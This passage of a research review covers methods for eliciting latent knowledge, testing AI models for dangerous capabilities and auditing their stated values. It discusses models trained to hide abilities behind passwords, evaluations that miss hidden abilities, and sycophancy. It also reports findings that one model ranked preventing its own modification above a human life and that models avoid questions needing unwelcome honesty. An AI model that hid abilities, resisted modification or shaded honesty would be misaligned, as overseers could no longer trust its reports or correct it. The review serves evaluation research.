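They also had trouble reproducing the original results. On the chatbot replies, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent. The misconceptions test also leaked information, because its rule for contradictions used the answer key. On the question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, for example, the rule required the same label for the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. A model that knew London was wrong would then learn that the others were wrong too. The 90.9 percent is therefore probably too high a measure of what the model knew.

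### Whether coherent answers are the model's own

Coherence by itself rules out very little. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions without affirming both a statement and its negation. Requiring the labels to predict one another leaves only answers that follow some pattern the model recognizes. But the answers of an astrologer or a political party also follow a pattern, as do the verdicts of the reviewers who call long programs safe. The human simulator can pass any test of coherence that the direct translator passes.

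Burns has suggested that a model contains only a few such sets of truth-like answers, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing what many groups believe helps a model predict internet text. Their argument seems stronger, at least for models trained on such text.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested elicitation methods on data where another pattern is more prominent than truth. When the task was to judge the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead, including a probe trained on easy, correctly labeled comparisons of numbers. In mathematics, adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points,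 while changing the tense of a solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

The methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics. This is a problem if models often have no settled answer, because a method that is always confident can't show when there is none to find. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed on questions nobody can check.

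*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a mathematical condition under which making a model's answers more coherent improves them. The condition is that the model's expectations from its original training closely approximate the process that generates the true data. This is reasonable for school mathematics but doubtful for a question on which most of the training text repeats the same mistake.

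Checking answers against the model's other outputs is a better test than checking whether they are coherent. In the vault, a predictor that represents the theft should predict that a moved camera would show an empty pedestal. Answers about the diamond could be coherent but unrelated to such predictions, in which case they wouldn't reflect what the predictor represents.

### Training across levels of oversight

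In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) keep the fallible judges but tell the model about their faults by describing the judge in each training prompt. After training, they describe a better judge than any the model has seen and test whether the model's behavior improves to match.

In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. If the user was wrong, saying so earned the model 1 point, and agreeing earned it s points, where s was the judge's "suggestibility". In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated its value. When the prompt then stated that s was zero, the model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 percent after the same training without stated values and 47.6 percent after training with the stated values shuffled among the examples. So the model was using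 the stated values. The results were unstable, and three of the nine training runs failed to reduce the tendency to agree. The training also rewarded honesty more than agreement whenever s was below 1, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had already seen.

In the other experiment, a model trained only on politically slanted writing was even-handed 49.8 percent of the time. This rose to 64.8 percent when the training included descriptions of the slant and the model was afterward asked for unbiased writing. Before any training on slanted writing, the model scored 82.0 percent, so the method prevented a little under half of the drop.

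If a model could simulate a judge who sees everything, its answers would match the direct translator's. Neither experiment tests whether a model can generalize from descriptions of ordinary judges to such a judge, because people can easily check one-digit sums and recognize slanted writing. The idea is also hard to apply to prompt search. A search scored on fallible labels would tend to select an accurate description of the fallible judge. The researcher would then have to replace it with a description of a better judge, and would have no labels to show whether the change had helped.

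## Measuring dangerous capabilities

AI companies and governments test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. They can usually check whether the model succeeded, for example by seeing whether its attack on a practice network worked. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the prompt may have failed to elicit it.

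### Why evaluators look for strong prompts

A plain prompt can make a model seem much less capable than it is. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven harmless benchmarks, using the plain prompt from a public leaderboard and several better ones. On medical calculations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 21.0 percent right with the plain prompt and 35.3 percent when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's o3 Mini, which reasons before answering anyway, only went from 34.0 to 34.7 percent with its best prompt. If these had been questions about a dangerous subject, and models scoring below 30 percent counted as safe, Claude would have counted as safe with the plain prompt but not when asked to reason step by step.

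Plain prompts can also mislead evaluators about which model is most capable. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) ranked models under default prompts and again under optimized prompts. The correlation between the two rankings averaged less than 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The institute uses "elicitation" broadly, to include giving a model internet access or having several copies criticize each other's work. A web search can supply facts that aren't in the model's weights, so some of what evaluators call elicitation is inducing, as that term is used for prompts.

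In its guidelines, METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives three reasons for this effort. Someone might steal a model or modify it to improve its abilities. If a company releases the model widely, many users will try many prompts, and some may find one that the evaluators missed. And a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the specific test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

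A single success is strong evidence of a capability if luck is unlikely to explain it. If a model writes a long, working program, it can evidently do so under that prompt, even if many other prompts failed. One correct answer to a four-option question is not strong evidence, because a random guess would be right a quarter of the time.

Failures are much weaker evidence than successes. Suppose a model fails all of 100 attempts at a task. Its true success rate with that prompt could still be 3 percent, because a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5 percent of the time. Someone else who made 100 attempts at that rate would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. This would be most worrying if the user could recognize the success, as with a program that visibly works. The 100 failures are also almost no evidence of how the model would do with other prompts. *Assuring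 agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post about UK AISI's work, similarly notes that pass rates don't indicate whether more engineering effort would solve more tasks.

The absence of something from a model's ordinary output is even weaker evidence that the model doesn't know about it. *Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from three leading models, and none resolved a problem through divine intervention or unexplained coincidence. When asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 80 to 87 percent of attempts. One person did all the labeling, and listing plot devices is easier than using them in a story, but the models clearly knew about these solutions.

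### When the source of an ability matters

If a user can do harm by pasting in an easily obtained prompt, the risk is real whether the prompt elicited the model's ability or induced it.

Chess puzzles are a harmless example. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six prompt-search methods on eight models. They used 559 puzzles for the searches and tested the resulting prompts on 559 others. For Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, an inexpensive Google model, the best method produced prompts that averaged 930 characters and raised the model's score from 26.3 to 33.9 percent. The whole study cost about $800 for 141 searches, or less than $6 per search. If solving chess puzzles were dangerous, the risk should be judged by the 33.9 percent score, since almost anyone could afford to find such a prompt or copy it.

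In this case, most of the gain probably came from eliciting an ability Flash Lite already had. One of the prompts consists of the original one-sentence instruction and three solved puzzles, with no added advice, and a few solved puzzles can't contain the answers to hundreds of others. Two other methods used no second model and only added puzzles that Flash Lite had solved correctly. They reached 32.4 and 33.2 percent, which accounts for most of the improvement. GEPA, which had a stronger model rewrite the instructions, reached only 27.0 percent.

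Part of the gain may come from better formatting. With the original prompt, 4.9 percent of Flash Lite's moves counted as illegal, although the prompt listed every legal move. If the examples turned these into ordinary attempts, that alone would have raised the score by roughly 1 to 3 points.

The improvement also didn't clearly carry over to playing chess. When Flash Lite played from ten starting positions against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, the optimized prompt did not significantly improve the average quality of its moves. Similarly, a prompt could raise a model's score on questions about a dangerous subject without helping it with the harmful task itself, in which case the higher score would not indicate a greater risk.

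The source of the ability matters more when evaluators want to know what the model adds. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improved its answers by asking a stronger one yes-or-no questions. The tests covered harmless problems in science, mathematics and coding. With ten questions or fewer, the small model closed 23 to 72 percent of the performance gap on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

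Suppose the small model solves 40 percent of problems alone, the strong model solves 80 percent, and the questions close half the gap. The pair then solves 60 percent, and an evaluator who credited that full score to the small model would overstate its ability by 20 points. A user with only the small model would get 40 percent, while a user who also had the strong model could ask it directly and get 80. Restricting access to the small model would therefore do little to prevent harm.

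A strong model that writes an optimized prompt can supply expertise in the same way, though a fixed prompt can hold much less of it. The ten answers in this experiment are new for every problem, so over 1,000 problems they can total up to 10,000 bits.

A prompt can still create a risk if writing it took a specialist's expertise, because a beginner can use it once the specialist has shared it. Evaluators should therefore estimate the skill and resources needed to find a prompt separately from those needed to use it. UK AISI already considers how much skill, subject knowledge and computing power different malicious users would have.

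Under METR's rule, evaluators may give the model general facts that would help with nearly any task, such as the current date or how the tools work. If the model fails because it lacks expertise in the subject or a hint needed for one particular task, that counts as a real failure. Evaluators may try to reduce real failures on a set of practice tasks, but they must not correct the ones that remain on the test.

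This is close to the distinction between eliciting and inducing. An optimized prompt can make the two hard to tell apart, because a page of advice about one subject may help with every task in the test and still supply expertise the model lacked. METR describes its categories as informed guesses that it had not tested experimentally.

### Measuring what training adds

Evaluators can also train a model on examples of a task and see how quickly it improves. Fast improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea precise with a measure called excess description length (EDL).

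The calculation starts with the model's loss on each example just before it trains on that example. If the model gives the correct answer a probability P, the loss is −log₂ P bits. A model with no idea about a yes-or-no question gives each answer a probability of one half, so its loss is 1 bit. If ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the losses on n examples, and L is the average loss on held-out questions after training, then

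EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

The sum is the number of bits needed to send all the correct answers to someone who has a copy of the model and trains it in the same way as the answers arrive. Subtracting n × L removes the uncertainty that would remain even with the trained model. The difference is the information that the model learned and can use on new questions.

The table works this out for eight invented yes-or-no examples.

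| Training | Losses on the eight examples, in bits | Sum | 8 × final loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicits an ability | 1.0, 0.2, then 0.1 six times | 1.8 | 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Teaches an ability | 1.0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 | 6.6 | 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Uses random answers | 1.0 eight times | 8.0 | 8 × 1.0 = 8.0 | 0 |

In the first row, the model absorbs only 1 bit, and its probability of answering a new question correctly rises from 50 to about 93 percent. In the second row, it absorbs 1.8 bits, but the probability rises only to about 66 percent. The last row is a control with random answers. A model can memorize them, but they don't help with new questions, so EDL is zero.

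The difference between 1.0 and 1.8 bits would be too small to be conclusive on its own, but more data makes it much clearer. Suppose there are eight more examples, with losses following the same pattern. The model in the first row stays at 0.1 bits per example, so its EDL is still 1.0. The second model's loss keeps falling by 0.05 per example, to 0.25 on the last example and 0.20 after training, so its EDL rises to 10.0 − 16 × 0.2 = 6.8. EDL per example has fallen from 0.125 to about 0.06 bits for the first model and risen from 0.225 to 0.425 bits for the second.

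Donoway and colleagues predict this pattern. EDL per example falls steadily with more data when training elicits an ability, but it can rise for a while when training teaches one. This is because the model has to learn several parts of the task before it can do the whole.

One example can elicit an ability because the model may only need to learn which of its abilities to use. The answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can already add learns from one example that the questioner wants the number.

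### What experiments have found

*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper, applies EDL to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example often unlocked a large part of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

Some of the best evidence comes from changing what a model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues report that when they first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, later training on a related task required 10 to 100 times less information and looked like eliciting rather than teaching. EDL also fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the answers in the training data.

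Researchers often save computing power by training only a small set of added parameters, or weights. This did worse than training the whole model once the information each trained weight had to hold, measured by EDL, passed a threshold. That threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight for elicited abilities and more than 1 bit for taught ones. Donoway and colleagues describe these thresholds as empirical observations without an established theoretical explanation.

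*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limited how many weights training could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95 percent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights.

The capacity calculation for prompts also applies to weights. At 32 bits each, 10 to 100 weights can hold at most 320 to 3,200 bits. That seems too little to teach a complex skill, so the model probably already had much of the recovered ability. The argument is weaker for the 95 percent result, because tens of thousands of weights can hold hundreds of thousands of bits. Some of the gap may also come from formatting, since a model trained only to predict text may continue a question instead of answering it.

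Formatting can distort EDL as well. A model that quickly learns to write "The answer is" will show rapid improvement that has little to do with the task, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself. EDL also depends on the training method, so researchers should keep the method fixed when they compare tasks or models. EDL measures any improvement in prediction, whether it comes from understanding the subject or from a shortcut in the data.

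### Using EDL on prompts

Donoway and colleagues built EDL for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on questions with correct answers. One way to extend it to prompts would be to add solved examples to a prompt one at a time, recording the model's loss on each before adding it. The final loss would be measured on held-out questions with the full prompt. The formula would be the same, with a growing prompt in place of changing weights, but no study seems to have checked whether EDL distinguishes eliciting from inducing when applied to prompts.

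The extension has a serious weakness if a second model writes the prompt. Suppose the second model is an expert that sees one example, recognizes the subject and writes a page of excellent advice. The tested model's losses would fall immediately, as in the first row of the table, and EDL would be about 1 bit. This would look like eliciting, although the second model supplied the expertise. EDL measures only the information absorbed from the examples, so it excludes anything that enters another way.

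Researchers could partly avoid this by having a copy of the model under test write the prompts. Comparing the results with those from the expert's prompt would give a rough idea of how much the expert had supplied, although some of the difference may arise because a weaker model is worse at writing prompts.

### Models with hidden abilities

The methods above are hard to check on ordinary models because nobody knows for certain which abilities a model has. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password. They also used a technique called circuit-breaking to make a second kind of model, whose hidden abilities were harder to bring out than those of the first.

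The researchers compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the more resistant model. Combining methods also seemed to help. The researchers recommend fine-tuning for capability tests wherever possible.

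A failed prompt search is weak evidence that a model can't do something, especially if the task requires a long answer. Fine-tuning is more likely to bring out a hidden ability, but it can also teach a new one, so evaluators who use it should report how many examples it took, and ideally EDL. A fine-tuned score may also overstate what users could do if they can reach the model only through a company's website, because they can't fine-tune it. That score is more relevant if the weights are public or someone steals them.

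Models with hidden abilities can also show how good an evaluator's own search is. METR suggests testing evaluation procedures on password-locked models. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30 percent chance that a new model has a certain dangerous ability. If their search finds such abilities 90 percent of the time, a failed search lowers the chance to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7), or about 4 percent.

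If the search finds an existing ability only 40 percent of the time, a failed search lowers the chance that the model has the ability to about 20 percent. A failed search therefore means very little without an estimate of how often the same search finds abilities that are present. That estimate will be imperfect, because deliberately hidden abilities may be easier or harder to find than ones a model has never displayed.

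### What evaluators should report

Current guidance covers much of basic experimental practice. In its protocol, UK AISI asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of the search and record failures as well as successes. METR asks evaluators to describe why the model failed in each unsuccessful test run and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve its performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the result. NAAIMES (2026), an international network whose members include Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, has published best-practice guidance on elicitation for outside evaluators.

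*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post, asks AI companies to publish enough detail for outsiders to judge how good their elicitation was. When a result depends on an optimized prompt, companies and outside evaluators should also publish at least four more details. The chess study is a good example to follow for most of them.

| What to report | What readers can judge from it | In the chess study |
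|---|---|---|
| Search budget | How hard the evaluators tried, and whether a user could afford the same | 141 searches with six methods, for about $800 in all |
| Examples used | How much information the search had about the answers | 559 puzzles, separate from the test |
| The prompt's content | Whether it supplies facts or expertise | Full prompts, including one with three solved puzzles and no added advice |
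| A control | How much of the gain needed the search or the model's own ability | Prompts tried on other models, but none chosen for lacking chess ability |

Even a fairly thorough search can miss a better prompt. The best of the six methods raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's puzzle score from 14.5 to 16.3 percent, while a prompt that Lesort and colleagues had optimized for a weaker model, Jev 1.13, raised it to 17.6 percent. The difference is small, but trying the best prompts optimized for other models takes little extra work, and evaluators could do it before reporting that a search had failed.

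A good simple prompt is a useful control. Aali and colleagues found that accuracy, averaged across models and tests, was 61.4 percent without a request for reasoning, 66.2 percent with one and 66.3 percent with the more elaborate prompt searches. Comparing the searches only with the first figure would attribute a gain of nearly 5 points to them, when almost all of it can be achieved by asking the model to reason.

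A second control is to try the prompt on a model that lacks the dangerous ability. Evaluators could also give the prompt to people with no access to a model, since the instructions in it may help them directly. If either the second model or the people do nearly as well as the model under test, the danger comes mostly from the prompt.

Publishing a prompt that reliably makes a model do something harmful could be dangerous. The forum post recommends that companies share dangerous test questions with governments, auditors and other laboratories, and publish only a small subset. The same arrangement would work for prompts. The public report could still give the prompt's length, who or what wrote it, the number of examples and the results of the controls.

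## Auditing stated values

One success can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but one endorsement of a value shows much less, because the model may endorse the opposite just as readily. An audit of a position X can make three different claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Some prompt makes the model say X | A prompt that reliably produces X |
| The model tends to say X in ordinary use | Answers under many wordings and settings like those of real users |
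| The model acts on X | Choices in tasks where holding X would make a difference |

An optimized prompt on its own supports only the first claim. The search kept that prompt because it produced X, so it is not a fair sample of what users write. Even a short prompt can supply the one bit needed to choose a side. If the prompt stays in the context during a task, it may also have induced the model's actions.

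The first claim can still matter, for instance to a company that wants to know whether any user could make its chatbot praise a massacre. The claim also needs testing, because searches for such prompts can fail. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) searched for prompts that would make five models answer opinion questions as people in each of 15 countries do. With a hand-written prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries were from one another. Optimized prompts reduced this ratio to 1.94. Some of the remaining gap may come from comparing one model's choices with averages over many people.

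### What a yes-or-no answer measures

The second claim is hard to establish even with plain questions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, with various amounts of reasoning, on 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. In each dilemma, one option does harm or breaks a rule for a greater good, and the other follows the rule.

Like the paired statements in personality tests, two opposite questions separate a position from a bias: whether the model approves of the first course, and whether it opposes it. Let p₁ be the probability of "yes" to the first question and p₂ the probability of "no" to the second. Both answers favor the course, so

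stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1 and bias = p₁ − p₂.

Suppose a model says it approves of a course 80 percent of the time when asked whether it approves, and says it opposes the course 60 percent of the time when asked whether it opposes it. Then p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.4. The stance is 0.2, a weak leaning toward the course, and the bias is 0.4 toward "yes".

This bias could come from the word "yes" or from its place in the list of options. To separate the two, Huang printed "yes" first in some questions and "no" first in others. The average of the biases under the two orders gives the effect of the word, and half their difference gives the effect of position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias in the study, −0.91 with "yes" printed first. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21, so the model favored both "no" and whichever option came last.

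Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, which revealed a third source of bias. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna had an ordinary yes-or-no bias of only −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed. In the ordinary format, a pull toward the word "no" had probably canceled this out. An auditor who only reversed the question would have rated Luna among the least biased models, although it had the largest bias of this third kind. More reasoning reduced that bias to 0.22 but left the ordinary measure almost unchanged.

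The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided. A model can therefore look unbiased merely because the auditor chose easy dilemmas.

Asking for an answer in free text avoids most of these problems. The models took a side in 97.5 percent of their free-text replies, and two judge models from different companies agreed on how to classify 99.3 percent of the replies they both scored. The median correlation between these stances and the models' numerical ratings of the same courses of action was 0.87. This is good evidence that the models had fairly stable positions on these dilemmas. But the dilemmas are well known, and Huang never changed the stories themselves.

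### How much comes from the wording

An auditor also has to separate the effect of wording from random variation. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, using five equivalent questions for each. The answer changed at least once for 17.1 percent of the 1,600 model-stereotype pairs.

A fair comparison used 320 of these combinations, taking three answers at a time. The answer changed in 10.5 percent of cases when the three wordings differed and in 6.3 percent when the same wording was repeated three times. So more than half of the instability would have appeared without any rewording, even at a temperature of zero.

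Changing the task or setting mattered more. Gan and colleagues also varied the task, the model's assigned role, the perspective and the tone, and used the average over 360 prompt templates as their reference. An audit of 200 responses from a single template differed from this reference by 10.6 percentage points on average. With 200 responses spread randomly over all the templates, the error was 1.9 points. However, the researchers chose the templates, and real users may ask about stereotypes quite differently.

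Ordinary significance tests can also mislead auditors who use several wordings. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) had models play shoppers and asked whether they wanted to buy some sneakers. They split 50 equivalent messages about the sneakers into two groups and tested whether the shoppers preferred one group. Because the messages were equivalent, a test at the 5 percent level should have found a difference about 5 percent of the time. Two standard tests found one more than 80 percent of the time in some setups.

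The standard tests treat each simulated shopper as independent. But a phrase that makes one shopper keener tends to make the others keener too, so adding shoppers doesn't average out the effect of the phrase. Helm and Priebe instead calculate the average difference between two messages, dⱼ, for each pair of wordings j. Their test statistic is

T = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m.

The test then randomly reverses the signs of the d values many times. The p-value is the share of these trials in which the new average is at least as far from zero as T. For the same number of queries, adding new wordings usually made the test better at detecting real differences than repeating existing ones did.

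The number of wordings also limits how small the p-value can be. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs. The original pattern and its reverse always give an average as far from zero as T, so the p-value from all 32 patterns can't fall below 2/32, or about 6 percent. An auditor therefore needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5 percent level, however many times the model answers each one.

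### Answers that look good

Averaging over wordings doesn't help if every wording encourages the same polite answer. Survey researchers often deal with this by describing an imaginary person and varying several details at once, such as nationality, job and religion. Respondents judge the whole person, which makes it less obvious that the researcher is studying prejudice.

In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave four such surveys to 11 open models and to about 500 people per survey. In one, respondents rated how close they could imagine being to a person, from "should not come to Germany" to "family member". People gave lower ratings to Muslims and, most strongly, to the unemployed. Some models instead rated people from Syria significantly higher than people from Poland or Ukraine, and the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B gave unemployed people its highest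 ratings.

Weeber and colleagues conclude that the technique doesn't reduce socially desirable answers in models as it does in people. They suggest that naming a disadvantaged group triggers behavior the models learned in later training, since negative biases still appeared in less explicit tests. This looks like a demand effect, but the favorable ratings may also be what users normally get when they name the group. If so, the ratings could support the second claim for prompts that name the group, but they would be poor evidence of how the model treats someone whose background it has to infer from a name or dialect.

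### Coherent preferences and unstable answers

The most ambitious audits try to measure a whole system of values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. The model had to choose A or B, and the researchers swapped the order and combined the answers. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², chosen to fit

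P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability.

The formula fitted larger models' preferences better, and those preferences formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices among three outcomes would form a cycle 25 percent of the time, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1 percent of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed similar when the questions were asked in seven languages, contained spelling errors or used different option labels.

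The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues tested a similar comparison with the same model and 11 countries. GPT-4o again favored some countries when it answered on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" in every comparison when it answered on a five-point scale that included a neutral option.

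These results don't contradict each other. Someone who thinks two charities are equally good will still pick one if told to. A model can pick the same option nearly every time without preferring it much, because in the formula the probability of a choice depends on the difference in utility relative to the noise. The utilities in the study run from about −3 to 3. If two outcomes differ by only 0.1, the model will choose the better one 92 percent of the time when each has a standard deviation of 0.05, and 53 percent of the time when each has a standard deviation of 1.

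The two papers disagree about whether the forced choices reveal a value. Khan and colleagues attribute the choices largely to the question format. Mazeika and colleagues think they reflect deeply ingrained preferences, and point out that a model may deny such a preference if asked directly. The neutral answer could be a polite response learned in training. Neither experiment settles this, because both rely on the model's answers.

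Mazeika and colleagues combine answers and compare very different outcomes, which makes a consistent ranking easier to find, while Khan and colleagues ask narrower questions and test how each change of format affects the answers. Reversing the answer scale or asking for a number instead of text often moved their models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) helps reconcile the results. The researchers had five models make choices either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 50 outcomes, the rankings in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the implied exchange rate was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. When writing the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing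 a modification of the AI above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did not do so for any region when writing the news article or the Reddit post, or when given no context.

Paraphrasing had a much smaller effect. When Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries on qualities such as culture and democracy, changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30. So Mazeika and colleagues were probably right that large models have a stable broad ranking that places saving a life above receiving money. The evidence for a fixed exchange rate between lives is much weaker. The 2026 paper *Incoherent Values?* questions whether the rankings extend to new cases. It tested 100 series of progressively better options and found signs that improving an option didn't always make models more likely to choose it.

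### From statements to actions

Evidence for the third claim has to come from tasks. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. All 20 tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such questions scored 310 points lower on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. This corresponds to a

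1 / (1 + 10^(310/400)) = 14 percent

chance of choosing such a question over one that differed only in this respect. A model could therefore endorse honesty in every survey and still avoid situations that call for it.

Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, so Mazeika and colleagues' finding doesn't depend on hypothetical choices. But picking a task is only one kind of action, and it isn't clear that a model gives anything up by doing a boring task. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites research in which models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice on donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. An auditor should therefore test the behavior the claim is about.

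### Indirect methods

Some auditors infer a model's position from a task instead of asking for it. In *PRISM*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2024) had 21 models write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. Another model rated how far each essay agreed with its statement. The models refused to write 1 percent of the essays and refused to answer 13 percent of direct questions. Most models scored as economically left-wing and socially liberal. Scores from the essays correlated with scores from direct questioning at 0.83 on economic issues and 0.56 on social ones.

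Azzopardi and Moshfeghi regard the smaller number of neutral results as a sign of accuracy, but a model with no position might also argue for one when asked to write an essay, because essays are expected to take a side. Their rater matched human judgments 88.6 percent of the time. They also assigned the models extreme political roles, which showed the range of positions each would argue for. This separates the two explanations fairly well, although they leave tests of other essay prompts to future work.

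*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a list experiment, which lets people admit to an unpopular view without stating it. One group says how many statements on a list they agree with, and another group does the same for that list plus a sensitive statement. The difference between the average counts estimates support for the extra statement. Chupilkin's list had two scientific facts and two falsehoods. Adding "Mass surveillance can sometimes be justified" raised the count for all three models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never agreed with the statement when asked directly.

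Chupilkin also tried adding "The Sun rises in the West" instead, which had no effect, so the longer list alone didn't raise the count. But the list does little to conceal the model's answer. Anyone who knows basic science will agree with exactly two of the original statements, so answering "three" amounts to endorsing the extra one. Chupilkin may therefore have found another effect of question format rather than a concealed belief. A better list would include harmless matters of opinion, so that the count didn't reveal whether the model agreed with the extra statement.

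### Automated auditors

An automated auditor is a model that writes scenarios to probe another model. In Petri, a tool for such audits, the auditor receives a short instruction about what to investigate, invents a situation, and talks to the target model over many turns. A judge model then scores the transcript. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) notes that the auditor can normally return to an earlier point and try a different approach. The audit is then in effect a prompt search, so a success after many attempts supports only the first claim.

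Selecting transcripts has a similar effect. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing techniques on models with known hidden behaviors. In one setup, Petri produced about 318 conversations per model, and an investigating agent received the 50 that scored highest for strange and concerning behavior. This is a sensible way to find a hidden behavior, but a behavior that appears in all 50 might occur in only 16 percent of the conversations, and those conversations weren't a sample of ordinary use.

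*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the background material an auditor receives can also affect what it elicits. Two auditors given different material could therefore report different rates of flattery in the same model.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) generated one set of 36 scenarios about self-preservation and used it for every model. It also audited one model three times to measure random variation. These steps make comparisons between models fairer, but the overall level of self-preservation measured still depends on how much the scenarios encourage it.

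Another check is whether the target can tell it is being tested. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from real working sessions and has the auditor continue them. The continuations seemed about as realistic as the original sessions, and much more realistic than Petri's usual invented scenarios. In 900 audits, no target said outright that it was being evaluated, though a model could suspect this without mentioning it.

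A realistic user can still pressure a model into an answer. Auditors could test for this by also instructing the auditing model to elicit the opposite answer, much as demand bounding pushes human participants in both directions. If the auditing model gets the same target to express both self-preservation and eager acceptance of shutdown, neither result shows a settled value.

### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model values candor over sparing people's feelings. The figures in this example are invented.

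The auditor first writes 20 pairs of plainly worded questions. One question in each pair asks whether it is better to tell someone an unwelcome truth, and the other asks whether it is better to spare them. The pairs cover four settings: a bare question, personal advice, a work email and a school essay. The model answers each of the 40 questions 25 times in free text, and a second model records which side, if any, each answer supports.

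Of the 1,000 replies, 74 percent favor candor, 15 percent favor sparing feelings and 11 percent take no side. Candor leads in 17 of the 20 pairs. If each pair were equally likely to favor either side, 17 or more would favor the same side about 0.3 percent of the time.

The share favoring candor has a standard deviation of 20 points across the pairs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 65 to 83 percent. Treating the 1,000 replies as independent would give 71 to 77 percent, which is too narrow because it leaves out the effect of wording. The result supports the second claim, at least for these four settings.

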